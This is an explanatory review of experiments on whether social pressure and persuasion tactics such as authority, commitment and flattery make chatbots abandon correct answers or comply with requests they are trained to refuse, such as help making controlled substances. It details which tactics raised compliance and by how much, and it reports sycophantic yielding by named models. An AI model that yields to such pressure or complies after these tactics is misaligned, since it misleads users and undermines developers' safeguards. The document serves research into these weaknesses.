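# Can Users Psychologically Influence AI Chatbots? The Experiments and the Ethics of Running and Publishing Them

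## What these experiments do and how they measure influence

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which developers first train to continue text, using a very large amount of it, and then train to answer users. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether users can influence these models with tactics that work on people, such as flattery, appeals to authority, making a small request to prepare for a larger one, and simple disagreement. In most of the experiments, researchers send a model the same question or request many times, with and without social pressure, and compare the replies. Social pressure means anything a user says to influence the model without offering a new reason or evidence, such as saying that an answer is upsetting. Pointing out an arithmetic error is not social pressure, because it offers a reason to change the answer.

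### How a model gets from context to reply

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model's context is everything it receives before its next reply: hidden instructions from the developer, the user's messages, and its own earlier replies. In the simple set-up that most experimenters use, the model keeps no other record of the conversation. The software resends the whole transcript at every turn, so the model's last answer is part of the input, just like the user's last message.

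Experimenters can therefore write the model's earlier answer themselves and test how it affects the next one. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used 240 short moral accounts. They took the accounts on which a model's verdict varied from run to run, inserted the less frequent verdict as the model's earlier answer, and asked again without any pressure from a user. Pooled over nine models, the verdict changed about half as often as it would have if the model had answered afresh. When the inserted verdict came with a paragraph of reasons, it changed only about 40% as often. An earlier reply thus makes the model more likely to give the same answer again, even if the model didn't write that reply. So a user who first gets a model to grant something small also changes the text from which it produces its next answer.

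After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to be an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Crowd-workers compare replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses those choices to train a preference model, a second program that predicts how highly people would rate a reply, and then adjusts the language model until its replies earn higher scores. The language model learns to help when raters reward clear and useful answers, and to refuse dangerous requests when raters favour refusals.

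Both lessons shift the probabilities of the model's replies rather than giving it rules to look up. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) collected 399 model-request pairs in which the same prompt, sent four separate times, drew at least one refusal and at least one non-refusal. With such requests, an experimenter can measure either an increase or a decrease in refusals.

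### Compliance, yielding and attitude shift

The experiments measure compliance, yielding and attitude shifts. Compliance is carrying out, in part or in full, a request that the developer has trained the model to refuse. In a harmless example from *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked a model to insult its user. Yielding is giving up an answer after the user disagrees with it. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, but when the user doubted this, it apologised and named India. An attitude shift is a change in the opinion or self-description that the model states. Sharma and colleagues also asked for comments on poems, and the comments on the same poem were warmer when the user said they liked it and cooler when the user said they disliked it.

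Yielding and attitude shift can overlap. Huang and Zhang describe a case where Claude Sonnet 5 judged it acceptable in all 21 trial runs to pour water on an open wound to clean it. It judged this wrong once the user was "fairly confident" of the opposite. The model both gave up an answer and changed a stated moral opinion.

Experimenters measure each outcome against a different standard, which is the main reason a result on one is weak evidence about another. They measure compliance as a departure from the developer's policy. Factual questions have right answers to check against, and a model that drops a wrong answer under pressure has improved. An opinion about a poem has no right answer, so experimenters can record only how much it changes.

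Results fail to carry over from one kind of user remark to another, even when the outcome measured is the same. Huang and Zhang compared remarks that assert the opposite verdict with remarks that only dispute the model's verdict, and ranked ten models by how far each kind moved them. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Asserting the opposite verdict moved GPT-5 mini by 38.1 percentage points, while only disputing its verdict moved it by 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved less when the user asserted the opposite (13.1 points) than when the user only disputed its verdict (21.7). Part of the difference between the rankings depends on how the experimenter collects the answer. When the model had to reply yes or no, the correlation rose to 0.65, or to 0.34 on a stricter reading of the same replies.

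A starker example comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the cost of accuracy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models drop factual answers, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests whether models flatter the user's self-image when giving advice. An experiment on refusals would probably not predict either ranking.

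### Controls, repeated runs and judges

To show that flattery caused a change, an experimenter needs a matched control, a prompt of similar length, tone and setting without the flattery. Huang and Zhang use about the strictest version available. They replay the same transcript with only the one line of pressure deleted.

A comparison can mislead when its two conditions differ in more than the factor being tested. SycEval, by Fanous and colleagues (2025), compared objections that the user raises before the model answers with objections raised afterwards, and reported that models gave way more often to the early ones. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed that at the two mildest of four strengths, only the early objection named an alternative answer. They added a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed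 the user by between 14.1 and 49.5 points. When the early and late objections matched in this respect, the timing effect reversed in three of the five set-ups. Because they tested small open models and SycEval tested commercial products, they do not claim to have corrected the original figure, but they have shown that it can't be attributed to timing alone.

A second message from the user may also change a reply regardless of its content, so some experiments add a neutral extra turn. In Huang and Cai (2026), *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, the user says only that they looked at the question again that evening. In a partly trained version of the open model OLMo-3 7B, the average chance that a planted verdict flipped after this remark was 46%. Huang and Cai count only flips beyond that level as yielding.

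In Jordan's experiment, by contrast, the neutral turn lowered compliance. When the model first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, compliance with the later request fell on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 points. Using that conversation as the baseline would have overstated the tested technique's effect by the same amount, so Jordan compares the technique with the request made on its own. In another control, the model first refuses something unrelated, which separates the effect of a related refusal from the effect of any refusal.

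Chatbots draw tokens by chance, so a single run proves little. Gupta and colleagues take 20 samples per question because a model that changes its answer in one run out of five will most likely keep it in any single run. An experimenter who records only the most probable reply will therefore report no effect. Huang and Zhang point out that even 21 identical answers in a row are consistent with a 13% chance of the opposite answer. More runs do not make up for too few questions, however. Jordan found that most of the variation was between requests, so adding new requests improved precision more than repeating the same ones.

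Researchers then have to classify the replies, which can number in the hundreds of thousands. Searching each reply for the right word can miss cases where the model yields, because a reply that retracts "Mars" in favour of "Venus" still contains "Mars". In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) compared text matching with a judge model, a second language model that reads and labels each reply. Relative to the judge, text matching missed about 18 points of yielding in one small model and about 24 in another. Using a judge model can also introduce errors. An early run in the same project put one model's initial accuracy at an impossible 100%, because the program that read the judge's labels searched for "CORRECT" and found it inside "INCORRECT".

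Researchers can check a judge model by having people label a sample of the replies and comparing the results. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) report that their judge agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 replies. Gupta and colleagues used kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Their judge scored 0.70 against the majority of four annotators, while pairs of annotators averaged 0.63 with one another. That is respectable, but the sample was only 48 replies, and the annotators themselves did not always agree on what counts as giving way. Jordan used two judge models from companies other than the tested model's developer, showed them only the final request and reply, and counted compliance only where both found it. Aamir and Bin Adil checked doubtful cases by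 hand and list the lack of a full human comparison as a limitation.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, a model answers 1,000 questions correctly. The experimenter replays each conversation twice and asks for the answer again, once after the user insists that the answer is wrong and once after the user makes a neutral remark of similar length. The model changes 300 answers after the user insists and 120 after the neutral remark.

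The 30% includes changes that happen without the pressure. Subtracting the 12% of answers that change after the neutral remark gives the effect of the pressure, 30% − 12% = 18 percentage points, or about 180 answers in the thousand. This is a net figure, since some answers may change after the neutral remark but not after the insistence, and the totals don't show how many.

Many papers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not.

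- Odds of a change after pressure: 300 / 700 ≈ 0.43
- Odds of a change after the neutral remark: 120 / 880 ≈ 0.14
- Odds ratio: (300 × 880) / (700 × 120) ≈ 3.14

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Here the odds ratio is 3.14, but only 2.5 times as many answers changed (300 compared with 120), not three times as many. The difference between the odds ratio and the ratio of the counts grows as changed answers become more common. Readers need the two percentages as well as the odds ratio, because the same 18-point rise gives an odds ratio of about 2.1 when it goes from 50% to 68% and about 23 when it goes from 1% to 19%.

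Some studies compute a paired odds ratio, which counts only the questions on which two kinds of pressure led to different results. Aamir and Bin Adil used it to compare an emotional appeal with bare doubt. In a small Llama model, 32 questions flipped only under the emotional appeal and 8 only under bare doubt, a ratio of 4.0. In a small Qwen model, 13 flipped only under the emotional appeal and 32 only under bare doubt, a ratio of 2.5 in the opposite direction. The size of the paired 4.0 should not be compared with that of the 3.14 above, because they are different quantities.

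### From 2022 to 2026

Perez and colleagues (2022) made the first large measurements in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used a language model to write test questions, some of which opened with a short biography of an imaginary user, and found that models trained on human ratings tended to echo the views the biography implied. A year later, Sharma and colleagues examined whether this also happened in ordinary use. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four kinds of task and found it in all five. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

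Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause in the ratings. Across 15,000 pairs of replies, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply the rater preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a reply being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful replies. The researchers concluded that human preferences were probably part of the explanation.

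Newer work makes the part played by human ratings look smaller. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, re-examined three collections of ratings and separated agreement with a user who is right from agreement with a user who is wrong. Preferred replies were more agreeable than rejected ones by 10.6 points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Exceptions include a 23.4-point margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies. Huang and Cai followed 30 lines of open models through 741 saved stages of training and found that most of the lines already yielded to users before the stage at which developers tune a model into an assistant, so ratings did not create the tendency in most of these models. Ratings may still strengthen it, since the later tuning increased yielding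 in some lines, though it reduced it in others.

Researchers have measured influence in many more ways since 2023. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Laban and colleagues (2023) in which asking only "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), simple statements of opinion led models to agree with a wrong belief in an average of 63.7% of cases across seven model families, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on about ten million clinical scenarios, each with either a neutral control or one of six kinds of social pressure. Experiments on refusals came later, including *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues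 (2026).

These figures can't be compared directly because each comes from a different instrument. Research also covers some kinds of influence much more than others. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with models that openly give up a correct answer, and one dealt with unspoken deference to the user's abilities. Recent models also differ in how they respond. On Huang and Zhang's moral accounts, an opposing opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points but had no measurable effect on Claude Opus 5, from the same developer.

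Researchers disagree about what such results show. Some think models respond to persuasion much as people do, others think the programs are sensitive to the wording of their input, and still others think training has taught models to defer. A separate dispute concerns what experimenters may do to a model, or with one, to find out, and how much they may publish about a technique that works.

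## The view that chatbots respond to persuasion much as people do

Seven researchers have made the fullest case for this view. Lennart Meincke, Dan Shapiro, Ethan Mollick and Lilach Mollick belong to the Generative AI Labs at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Angela Duckworth is a psychologist at the same university. Christophe Van den Bulte, a Wharton professor, joined them as an author on the second of their two studies. Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, developed the seven principles of persuasion that the studies tested.

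They call language models parahuman, meaning that the models act in ways that closely mimic human motivation and behaviour. In the first study, Meincke and colleagues write that AI systems lack consciousness and subjective experience, yet may behave "as if" they felt embarrassment or wanted to fit in. According to GeekWire, one of Shapiro's main conclusions was that language models behave more like people than like code. Because the thesis is about behaviour, experiments can test it. If a remark makes people more likely to agree to a request, it should make a model more likely to agree too.

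### Why training on human text might have this effect

The researchers' explanation follows the two stages of training. While a model learns to predict text, it processes countless passages in which people defer to experts, return favours and keep their commitments. If credentials usually come before agreement in human writing, then credentials in the model's context should raise the probability of agreeing words in its reply. For each principle, Meincke and colleagues paired a finding about people with a pattern they expected in the training text:

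- Authority: people defer to credible experts, and in text, titles and credentials often come before words of acceptance.
- Commitment: people who have taken a position try to act consistently with it, and thanks for past support often come before a further request of the same kind.
- Liking: people cooperate with those they like, and praise often comes before a request that the other person grants.
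- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return favours, and agreement often follows when a gift comes before a request.
- Scarcity: people place more value on what is running out, and deadlines often appear beside urgings to act.
- Social proof: people look at what comparable others do, and reports that many have adopted something often come before a recommendation.
- Unity: people favour members of their own group, and mentions of a shared identity often come before requests.

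The second stage is training on human ratings. Raters reward replies that seem polite, helpful and cooperative, and the researchers think this also unintentionally teaches the model to give way under social pressure as people do.

They call this the most plausible account but add, "We don't know exactly why persuasion works on language models". They did not count the patterns in training text or compare models trained on different text, so their experiments test whether the effect exists, not where it came from. Huang and Cai found that most open models already yielded before developers tuned them into assistants. This fits the part of the account about human text better than the part about ratings, although their finding concerns models changing their moral verdicts, not complying with forbidden requests.

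The strongest argument for this view is that the results mostly matched predictions the researchers took from research on people. Random sensitivity to added text wouldn't explain this, because it would lower compliance about as often as it raised it, and in the Wharton experiments the persuasion principles nearly always raised it. Some of the comparisons also use very similar prompts. In the second study, both versions of the authority prompt mention a famous scientist and a stranger, and differ only in which of them makes the request, so the famous name alone can't explain the difference in compliance.

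Other work is consistent with this view. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) describes simulated conversations in which AI systems with a lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests. Meincke and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lehr and colleagues in which GPT-4o seemed to change its stated opinions to match its earlier behaviour.

### The 2025 study of GPT-4o mini

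The first study, from July 2025, is now mainly of historical interest, and Meincke and colleagues, who ran it, call it preliminary. They tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model released the year before, on two requests it was supposed to refuse, insulting the user and explaining how to make a restricted drug. For each request and each of seven principles of persuasion, they ran 1,000 conversations with the principle and 1,000 without it, or 28,000 in total. On average, the model complied 33.3% of the time without the principle and 72.0% of the time with it.

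Compliance rose in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was flattery combined with the drug request, where the model already complied with the control prompt 99.9% of the time, which left almost no room for a rise. The seven control prompts asked for the same drug, and none contained the principle under test, yet compliance with them ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. Switching between two supposedly neutral wordings could therefore change compliance as much as any tactic did.

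The researchers then tried five further requests, in 70,000 more conversations. The average effect fell from 39 percentage points to 28. They also ran a pilot on GPT-4o, the larger model, with 49 pairs of prompts. In 12 pairs the control prompt succeeded every time, and in 10 pairs neither prompt ever succeeded. Across the other 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. It did not raise compliance in the first 22 pairs, so the average rise over all 49 was at most about 6 points.

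These results fit the thesis in direction but not in size. Meincke and colleagues note that the effects on GPT-4o mini were about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments. After the commitment tactic, the model complied with each request in 100% of conversations, which psychologists would hardly expect from a thousand people. Part of the reason may be that the thousand conversations are repeated draws from one system that starts afresh each time. They show precisely how that system responds to one wording, but not how responses vary among individuals. Neither Wharton study put the same requests to human participants, so neither allows a direct comparison.

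The web page on which Meincke and colleagues present the study says that claims of authority made the model 65% more likely to comply, but the increase was about 65 percentage points. Averaged over the two requests, compliance rose from 18.3% to 83.8%, which made the model more than four times as likely to comply.

### The 2026 study of three reasoning models

The second study appeared in May 2026 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Meincke and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all from their developers' smaller and cheaper lines. All three ran as reasoning models, meaning they produced a passage of deliberation before replying.

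The researchers dropped the insult and asked only for help making regulated substances. They began with the US government's lists of controlled drugs and of chemicals used to make them, sorted the candidates into pharmacological categories, and tested requests for each one on the models without persuasion. They then took one substance from each of six categories, choosing those for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

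For each principle they wrote one prompt that used it and one matched control, and they ran every combination 500 times:

3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 prompt types × 500 runs = 126,000 conversations

Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. Each principle in the table below was tested in 18,000 conversations, half of them with the control prompt. The odds ratios were calculated from rounded percentages, so their last digit is approximate.

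| Principle | Control | With the principle | Rise in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 5.5 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2.7 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 2.4 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 1.6 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 1.5 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 1.4 |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 | 1.9 |

All seven rises were statistically significant. When the researchers analyzed the three models separately, compliance rose for every principle in every model, and 19 of the 21 rises were significant. This is the best evidence that the effect is not peculiar to one company's training. But the 21 results are not fully independent, because all three models received the same seven pairs of prompts, so a flaw in one pair would affect three results.

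### Did persuasion double the odds?

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, gave the two pooled percentages and added that a persuasive prompt was enough to "more than double the odds" of a model obeying. The percentages themselves give slightly less than double:

- Odds with a control prompt: 35.3 / 64.7 ≈ 0.55
- Odds with a persuasive prompt: 51.3 / 48.7 ≈ 1.05
- Odds ratio: about 1.93

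The magazine's statement may still be right about a different calculation. When groups start from very different baselines, pooling them before computing an odds ratio usually pulls the ratio towards 1. Averaging the odds ratios for the seven principles (on a logarithmic scale, so that halving and doubling cancel out) gives about 2.1, compared with just under 2 in the pooled data. An analysis that also made the comparison separately for each model and substance could produce a still higher ratio.

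Most readers will take "odds" to mean "chance". The chance of compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, a factor of about 1.45, and did not double on either calculation.

A single striking example can mislead in the same way. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 6% to 66% compliance for one substance when the request came from a family member instead of a stranger. This is one of 126 combinations of model, substance and principle in the study. Compliance rose by 60 percentage points in this case, compared with 22 for the unity principle as a whole and 16 for the entire study.

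### Borderline requests and partial answers

The 16-point average covers only requests on which the models were already inconsistent. Like Jordan, the researchers chose requests with varying outcomes, which leave room for an effect to show. This choice can't have created the effect, because the control and persuasive prompts asked for the same six substances. But the 2026 study gives no estimate for requests that a model refuses every time, and those are likely to include the ones its developer worries about most. In the pilot on GPT-4o, where the researchers did not select requests this way, persuasion had no effect in the 10 pairs with a control rate of zero.

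Newer models often give part of an answer, so Meincke and colleagues graded replies as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance. In a partial answer, the model named materials but withheld key details such as quantities or temperatures. In a full answer, it gave a procedure with specific figures. The headline percentages combine partial and full compliance, according to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026). A change from refusal to a vague outline therefore counts the same as a change from refusal to a detailed procedure, and a change from an outline to a procedure does not count at all. Because the grades measure how specific an answer is, a confident procedure that would fail in a laboratory can still earn the top grade.

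A judge model assigned the grades. To check them, two people independently graded a random sample of 70 conversations, about one in 1,800, and the correlation between human and machine grades was about .73. Meincke and colleagues call this strong agreement, and it is high enough to show that the model's grades reflected real differences between replies. But a correlation measures whether two graders rank replies similarly, and a model can correlate well with people while drawing the line between refusal and partial help more leniently than they do. The true rates of compliance could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than 35.3% and 51.3%.

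The judge's mistakes are less of a problem for the difference between the two rates. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistake at the same rate in both conditions, the mistakes shrink the measured difference and cannot produce it. They could create a false rise only if they favoured the persuasive prompts, for instance because those prompts led to replies in a style that the judge misclassified as help. A sample of 70 conversations, divided among seven principles and two prompt types, has about five for each combination, which is too few to rule out such errors for any one principle.

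### One wording for each principle

Running each combination 500 times removes most of the variation caused by random token sampling. With 9,000 conversations on each side, chance would seldom shift a principle's result by more than about 1.5 percentage points. But the repetition doesn't show how much the results depend on wording, because each principle has only one pair of prompts. A different way of expressing flattery or authority might give a much larger or smaller effect.

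The controls again suggest how much this could matter. The seven control prompts asked the same three models for the same six substances, yet the rate at which the models complied ranged from 19% for the liking control to 57% for the social-proof control. That 38-point spread is more than twice the average effect of persuasion. Some of the controls probably encourage compliance by themselves. The social-proof control, for example, already made the request sound ordinary.

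For this reason, Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of the principles. The differences between the two studies support the warning. Authority raised compliance with the drug request by about 90 points in 2025 and by 10 points in 2026. Scarcity raised compliance with the insult request by 72 points in 2025 and by 9 points in 2026. Only commitment ranked first in both studies, and it also has the weakest control.

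### The commitment control

The commitment tactic takes two turns. The user first asks for something related that the model will readily provide, then makes the real request after the model has answered. In the example that Meincke and colleagues published from the 2026 study, the control consists of the real request alone. The 2025 commitment controls also lack the first turn. The researchers could have added one, since they gave that study's reciprocity and scarcity controls an extra turn to match the persuasive versions.

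The 36-point rise might therefore come from the model's earlier agreement, which would fit the principle, or from having any earlier exchange at all. The model might also be following the pattern of its earlier answer by giving a second one on a similar subject in a similar layout.

The extra exchange probably does not explain the effect of commitment, because a harmless first question lowered compliance in Jordan's experiment. The effect might have been even larger against a control of that kind. It is harder to rule out that the model is continuing a pattern, because even an inserted verdict influenced the next one in Huang and Zhang's experiment. Continuing a pattern does not require anything like a wish to appear consistent, which is the motive Cialdini's principle attributes to people.

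In a better control, the model would first comply with an unrelated request that was equally easy and got an answer of the same length and layout. If compliance still rose more after the related request, the relation between the two requests would have to matter. With commitment excluded, average compliance across the other six principles still rises from about 34% to 46%. That 12-point increase is about three-quarters of the published effect.

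### Whether reasoning protects a model

Meincke and colleagues found it striking that persuasion still worked on models that deliberate before answering. They conclude that the susceptibility lies in patterns the models absorbed during training, below the level of explicit reasoning. Their experiment can't establish this, because every conversation ran with reasoning on. Running the same models with reasoning off would show whether deliberation reduces the effect, increases it or makes no difference.

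They also say that reasoning models are more resistant, since persuasion raised compliance by about 40 points in the first study and by 16 in the second. They changed the models, prompts, requests and grading between the two studies, and any of these changes might explain the drop. They attribute part of it to the first study's insult request, which they describe as easier, but their own 2025 figures count against that explanation. Persuasion raised compliance by 39 points for the insult and 38 for the drug request, and without persuasion GPT-4o mini agreed to the drug request more often than to the insult.

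### Tactics that models detect

During testing, the newer models sometimes remarked in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that models that detect a tactic "rebel against it and do the opposite", and that compliance plummets. The researchers had to make some cues less conspicuous before they worked. They see this as another resemblance to people, who also become harder to persuade once they notice the tactic.

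The parallel is plausible, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because a person might also comply more after enjoying flattery or less after seeing through it. For either result to count as evidence, experimenters need a separate sign that the model detected the tactic, which its reasoning text could provide. They could sort the replies to a single prompt by whether the reasoning mentions the tactic, and check whether compliance is lower when it does. But the reasoning might mention the tactic because the model was going to refuse anyway, so a stronger test would vary how obvious the tactic is and predict in advance at what point it should backfire.

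The table's percentages come from prompts that the researchers had revised with these models' resistance in mind. They don't estimate the effect of an ordinary user's clumsy compliment, which might do nothing or make a refusal more likely.

### Surveys of people and surveys of AIs

In the same interview, Meincke and Shapiro reported that a model is more likely to do something if told that people in a survey said it should, but is unaffected if told that AIs in a survey said so. This result separates two things the word "parahuman" might mean. Social proof works on people mainly through others they regard as comparable to themselves, so a model that treated other models as its peers should follow the AIs. If a model instead reproduces patterns from human writing, it should follow the people, since its training text contains far more examples of people following people. The reported result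 favours the second meaning, as the researchers' explanation predicts.

However, they gave no figures for it, and one of their earlier results points the other way. In the 2025 study by Meincke and colleagues, the social-proof prompt for the insult request cited the share of other language models, not people, that had complied. Compliance was 90.4% when the prompt gave a low share and 95.8% when it gave a high one. The rise was small but statistically significant, and the model was an older one already near the maximum. The difference between human and AI opinion may hold only for newer models or for certain wordings.

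### No strategy that works best everywhere

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a wider set of tactics in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, in which one language model tried to convince another of a false claim. They compared each of eleven strategies with an attempt that followed no particular strategy, using 1,919 facts and four models (GPT-4o and three small open ones). They counted an attempt as successful if the listening model gave the false answer afterwards, so they measured acceptance of a falsehood rather than compliance with a forbidden request.

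The strategies' effects varied widely between models. Appeals to scarcity raised the success rate on a Llama model from 29% to 42%, but added less than 2 points on a Qwen and a Falcon model. Repetition raised the rate from 44% to 55% on the Qwen model and lowered it slightly on the Llama model. The effects also varied with the subject of the false claim. On GPT-4o, appeals to authority raised the success rate from 24% to 26% for false claims about a person, but lowered it from 11% to 8% for claims in a category called "life". The most dependable strategy was to make the message easy to read and process, which is not among Cialdini's seven principles. It worked best in every subject area for GPT-4o, while for each of the three open models the best strategy depended on the subject.

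In Ju and colleagues' tests, flattery cut the success rate for false claims about people on GPT-4o from 24% to 8%, and its overall success rate was below the baseline on all three open models. In the Wharton study, praise raised compliance by 7 points. These results don't contradict each other, because a compliment might make a model more willing to help without making a false statement more believable. Ju and colleagues also had each model play both persuader and listener when they tested the strategies, so a low score for flattery may mean that the model resists flattery or that it writes flattering messages with poor arguments.

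People also respond to different tactics in different situations, so the lack of a universal strategy is compatible with the parahuman thesis, but it limits what the thesis can predict. If a tactic works on people, there is some reason to expect it to raise a model's compliance, but very little basis for predicting how large the effect will be or whether the tactic will work on another model or with another kind of request.

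## The view that the results show sensitivity to text, not psychology

On one view, the experiments show only that any text in a model's context can change its reply, whether or not the same text would influence a person. A model that has just written a page of praise will tend to continue in the same tone, and a result that looks human can occur without a human-like process. People who hold this view can accept the Wharton figures and still doubt that "authority" or "liking" is the cause, given how much compliance rates varied between the control prompts alone.

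### Essays for and against Vladimir Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood*, published in *PNAS* by Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), reports the most useful test case. Its lead authors are Steven Lehr, who founded a company that applies machine learning to personnel decisions, and Mahzarin Banaji, a social psychologist at Harvard. The experiment's method comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. In an induced-compliance experiment, researchers get people to argue for something they don't believe and then ask for their opinion. People often move towards the position they argued for, especially if they think they chose to argue for it. Someone who was ordered to argue for it can attribute their action to the order, and so has no conflict to resolve.

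In the first of two studies, GPT-4o wrote an essay of about 600 words supporting Putin, opposing him, or explaining the normal distribution (the bell curve). The researchers then told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions". They asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales covering his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policy and his vision. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so that one rating couldn't influence another. They ran 50 conversations for each kind of essay. Ratings rose after the favourable essay and fell after the hostile one.

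Lehr and colleagues recognised that the essay's tone might have carried over into the ratings, which they call a context window effect. Lehr said in an interview for *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) that he had at first expected to find only this effect. The second study, with 900 conversations, was designed to separate this explanation from the psychological one. In half the conversations, the researchers ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that they already had enough essays on one side and needed more on the other. Psychologists use the same method to give human volunteers an illusion of choice.

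The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations, with zero as the average of the whole study.

| Essay | Model ordered to write it | Model told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.759 | 2.322 |

Offering GPT-4o a choice widened the gap by 0.563, and the increase was statistically significant for both the favourable and the hostile essays. But about three-quarters of the larger gap (1.759 / 2.322 ≈ 76%) appeared without any choice. People who write under orders usually shift little or not at all, so dissonance theory does not predict most of GPT-4o's shift. Lehr and colleagues accept that a context window effect may explain this part.

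### How firm the result is

The researchers describe both studies as preregistered, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They had collected the data for the first study before registering it, but report that they had not looked at them. They registered the second study on 21 October 2024 and began collecting data the next day, so hindsight is less likely to have shaped the result about choice. GPT-4o sometimes gave a number that didn't match its own words, such as 3.5 for a leader it had described as between "slightly" and "somewhat" bad, and the researchers decided to combine the two after they had registered their plans. The effect of choice was significant whether they used the words, the numbers or both.

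They also report far larger effects than experiments on people do. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. In the second study, it was 4.2 between the favourable and hostile essays when the model had a choice and 3.2 when it did not. As in the Wharton studies, the conversations are repeated runs of one model, which vary much less than people do, so the same shift in opinion produces a larger d. In one pilot, when the model had a choice, all 50 hostile-essay conversations ended with a rating of exactly 2, and d reached 10.4 for a gap of 3.3 points. The raw ratings are easier to interpret. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing the favourable essay than after choosing the hostile one, and his effect on Russia two points higher. Those are large shifts for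 one short essay, but comparing them with shifts in people would require human volunteers to answer the same questions.

The twelve pilots are less consistent than the main study. In the first two, choice strengthened the effect of the hostile essay but not of the favourable one. The third was unclear, partly because ChatGPT's memory feature had interfered. The fourth, about Xi Jinping, had only 20 conversations per group and found no significant effect of choice. The researchers then added a step in which they asked the model to agree that it had, or had not, chosen freely. With this step, choice had an effect after both favourable and hostile essays about Xi, but only after favourable essays about the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi. Harvard's article describes the results for both leaders as confirmation, but these pilots support that only weakly. The added step also put more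 text about choosing into the context, which could itself have an effect.

### The critique and the reply

Cummins and colleagues responded in a short commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They argue that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme and unintuitive ways, and that explaining this doesn't require anything like a self. They also report that an essay's tone changed GPT-4o's ratings of Putin regardless of who had written the essay.

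The finding about authorship weakens any explanation of the basic shift in terms of dissonance. A person who reads someone else's essay may find it persuasive, but has done nothing that needs to be reconciled with an earlier opinion. If GPT-4o's ratings also move after it reads an essay by another author, then the shift towards its own essay doesn't show that the model is keeping its opinions consistent with its actions. But the finding doesn't explain the effect of choice. An essay's tone is the same whether its author volunteered or obeyed, so tone alone would not make the shift larger in one case.

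Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, reject the charge that they treated the model as a person. They point out that they wrote of mimicry and said the results do not indicate sentience. That is a fair answer to anyone who read them as claiming consciousness, but it doesn't address the objection that the results can be explained without even a functional self, because the original paper claimed that GPT-4o had developed "some functional analog" of one.

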